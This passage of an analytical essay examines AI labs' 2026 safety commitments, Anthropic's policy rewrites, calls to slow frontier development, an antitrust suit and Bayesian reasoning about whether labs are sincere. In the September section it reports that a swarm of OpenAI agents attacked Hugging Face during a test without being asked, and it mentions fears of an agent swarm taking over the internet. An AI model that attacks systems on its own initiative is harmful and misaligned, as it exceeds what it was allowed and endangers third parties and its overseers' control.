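The promise to match rivals' safeguards is also fragile because it requires evidence about every rival. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of providing convincing evidence, the chance that all five would do so would be about one in three.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. The April versions made clear that the company can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. In May the company rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered models that could significantly help a well-supported team. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, a model has to replace expertise that only a small number of specialists have, which looks like a higher bar.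 The company says the change better tracks the threat it is worried about. The policy still contains the promises that depend on competitors.

Anthropic lost some trust because of the rewrite. Williams and Freund report that some people now doubt the company's other commitments, and that their own first reaction was negative. They came round partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In Bayesian terms, their prior that Anthropic was committed to pausing was already low, so the rewrite could not lower it much. They also worry that companies which modelled their policies on Anthropic's will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

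### The calls to slow down in September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the slowdown he called for on 12 September. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

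Most of Anthropic's plan depended on companies in democratic countries agreeing on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and on governments trying to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. The one promise Anthropic could keep alone was to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

Rivals replied within hours. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). The head of Google DeepMind had also agreed by that evening (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes this as the four biggest labs setting aside years of feuds in nine hours.

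The replies contained no dates, limits or penalties, so no one could catch a lab breaking its word. An opportunistic lab would have sent the same replies. It might even have wanted the slowdown, since labs that slowed down together could save money on training and, as Amodei argued, would not sacrifice commercial advantage. Observers therefore had almost no reason to change their estimate of any lab's type.

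Such statements can still matter if the labs already prefer mutual restraint, because a public exchange can lead each lab to expect the others to hold back, even if it reveals nothing new about their motives. OpenAI and Anthropic did not break any promise when they later released cheaper models, but the releases gave rivals little evidence that a slowdown had begun.

The promise about evaluators was more informative. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages on its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) quotes this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* to show that a long report can be incomplete. An evaluator inside the company can see what its reports leave out. An opportunist that planned to cut corners would therefore have something to lose by letting evaluators in, although it could restrict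 them later. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, so it had kept this promise so far.

The developers' conduct probably changed opinion more than any of their statements did. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models had access to a shared message board, and noticed only after the Hugging Face attack. He reports that many people became far more alarmed about safety at the leading labs as they learned more. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry a few days before the essay, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Because he had worked inside both companies, his departure is stronger evidence than an outsider's criticism, though it is one person's judgement.

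### The antitrust suit

Six days after the essay, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now called. They claim that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

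The suit attached legal risk to statements that had seemed to carry none. If endorsing a slowdown exposes a company to damages, repeating the endorsement becomes a slightly better signal of sincerity. But legal risk also gives an opportunist a respectable reason to do nothing. A lab that refuses to discuss limits with its rivals might fear a court or might simply want to keep racing, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the refusal alone.

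US antitrust law mainly concerns agreements, and it generally allows companies to act alike if each decides separately. Published policies such as Anthropic's appendix may therefore be legally safer than a negotiated deal, because each lab can announce how it will respond to the others and then watch what they do, which is how players in a reputation model coordinate. The subscribers' case tests how far companies can go with such announcements before a court treats them as an agreement.

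### The announcements of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. He called this an experiment and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

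Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would gain. The estimates are medians from wide ranges, and those for the waiting periods assume that developers apply the waiting periods the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
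| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, and 4 weeks for the automation of nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months for fully automated AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for the automation of nearly all office work |

The training delay buys so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks that the model slightly underestimates the effect.

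A delay could work as a signal even if it did little for the world, because a signal depends on how much the lab gives up. If Anthropic led its American rivals by three months, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead. But if its researchers kept improving their methods during the delay, the next model would be better when training started, and the lab would lose less. Better security also protects the company's own property, so an opportunistic company might have wanted some of the same work done.

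Investors did not treat news of the delay as a sacrifice. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that the price rose about 8% in early trading. Other news may have contributed, but an opportunist would also delay if doing so raised the company's value.

Outsiders also could not tell whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished training a generation of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that faking a delay after such a public statement would be serious enough that somebody would expose it. The embedded evaluators could tell, since they could see whether the company had planned to start training in November.

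Published reactions mostly depended on what people had believed beforehand. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near a cliff. After the 14-day offer, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that his comparison should have used 85 instead of 50. His opinion of Anthropic's restraint fell once he had a specific number to judge.

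On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, present these limits as a way to preserve human control. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

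OpenAI gave up nothing by making this proposal, and an opportunist that expected the talks to fail could have made it too. The measurement is the valuable part, because if labs published a comparable figure for every model, including unreleased ones, rivals could check each other's conduct more often and recognise a breach more easily. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He warned that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

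### Did Anthropic reveal its type or learn something?

Critics can read Anthropic's February rewrite as an opportunist dropping a promise that was about to become expensive, while defenders can read it as a decision by people who care about safety and had concluded that pausing alone would not help.

In an invented example, observers initially give Anthropic a 20% chance of being committed to pausing whatever its rivals do, a 30% chance of being committed to restraint only if rivals join in, and a 50% chance of being an opportunist. When Anthropic rewrites its policy, the 20% falls to zero. How observers then divide the probability between the other two types depends on how likely each was to rewrite the policy openly.

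| Chance that a conditionally restrained lab rewrites openly | Chance that an opportunist rewrites openly | New belief in conditional restraint | New belief in opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| 30% | 60% | 23% | 77% |

In the first case, the rewrite destroys the company's reputation for pausing unilaterally but improves its reputation for conditional restraint. People who disagree about Anthropic may therefore agree about what it did and disagree only about what an opportunist would have done.

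There is a good argument that an opportunist would have kept the old policy. The footnote already let Anthropic proceed if rivals were careless, and Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined. The company says it could have defined them to make compliance easy. Relying on the footnote or defining the levels loosely would have preserved the appearance of a binding promise. Williams and Freund conclude that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one the company would not have followed.

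The timing favours the critics, because an opportunist would revise a promise just before it became binding. On 10 February Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing it would have obliged the company to show how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later the new policy removed that threshold, kept only a higher one and dropped the obligation. Anthropic did publish a report on the same risk for the newest model, and its new risk reports may cover similar ground.

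The defenders' reading also needs a correction. Anthropic had already allowed for reckless rivals in the 2023 and 2024 footnotes, so it did not discover in 2026 that a lone pause might fail. It says it had hoped governments and other companies would join in by the time the expensive safeguards were due, and it may have learned in 2026 that they had not.

Anthropic's conduct since then gives the defenders some support. The new policy did not obviously require the November delay, because Anthropic was not clearly ahead and not all of its rivals had shown strong safeguards. Williams and Freund had argued that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and Amodei has since proposed laws that would bind Anthropic too. Mowshowitz quotes him opposing both federal rules that would stop states from going further and any weakening of companies' liability for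 harm. An opportunistic company might support strict rules if they hurt its rivals more, but it would have less reason to defend its own liability.

The dispute with the Defense Department complicates both readings. Two days after the rewrite took effect, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. An opportunist interested mainly in contracts would have accepted them, and so would a company that gave up every restraint that rivals could undercut. Anthropic seems to treat some limits on how customers use its models as fixed, and to consider a pause worth using only if it works. Mowshowitz similarly thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. Observers may therefore need to estimate a separate reputation for each promise.

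The table gives evidence that could distinguish the two readings of the rewrite. The entries are inferences from the models.

| Event | If Anthropic is committed to restraint when rivals join in | If Anthropic is an opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals show strong safeguards | It matches them, and delays if it is behind | It finds their evidence insufficient |
| It gains a clear lead | It delays until it can show that it has contained the risk | It plays down the lead |
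| A model nears a danger threshold | It declares this early | It revises the threshold again |
| Congress considers a binding law | It supports provisions that cost it money | It supports mainly those that burden rivals |

A clear lead would be the best test, because Anthropic could then hold back without being overtaken by a less careful developer. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post expected Anthropic to keep its word until the last few months before superintelligence, since breaking it earlier would waste trust for little gain. The disguised enemy in Sobel's model behaves the same way, so good conduct in 2026 does not rule out a later betrayal.

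A threshold decision may come sooner. Under the July version of the policy, one of two ways to cross the highest threshold for AI research is a rough doubling of the rate of progress that probably comes from automated research. Amodei's remarks in September about faster progress do not show that a model has met this standard, but the embedded evaluators could compare what the company's leaders say about the speed of progress with the conclusions about the threshold in its risk reports.
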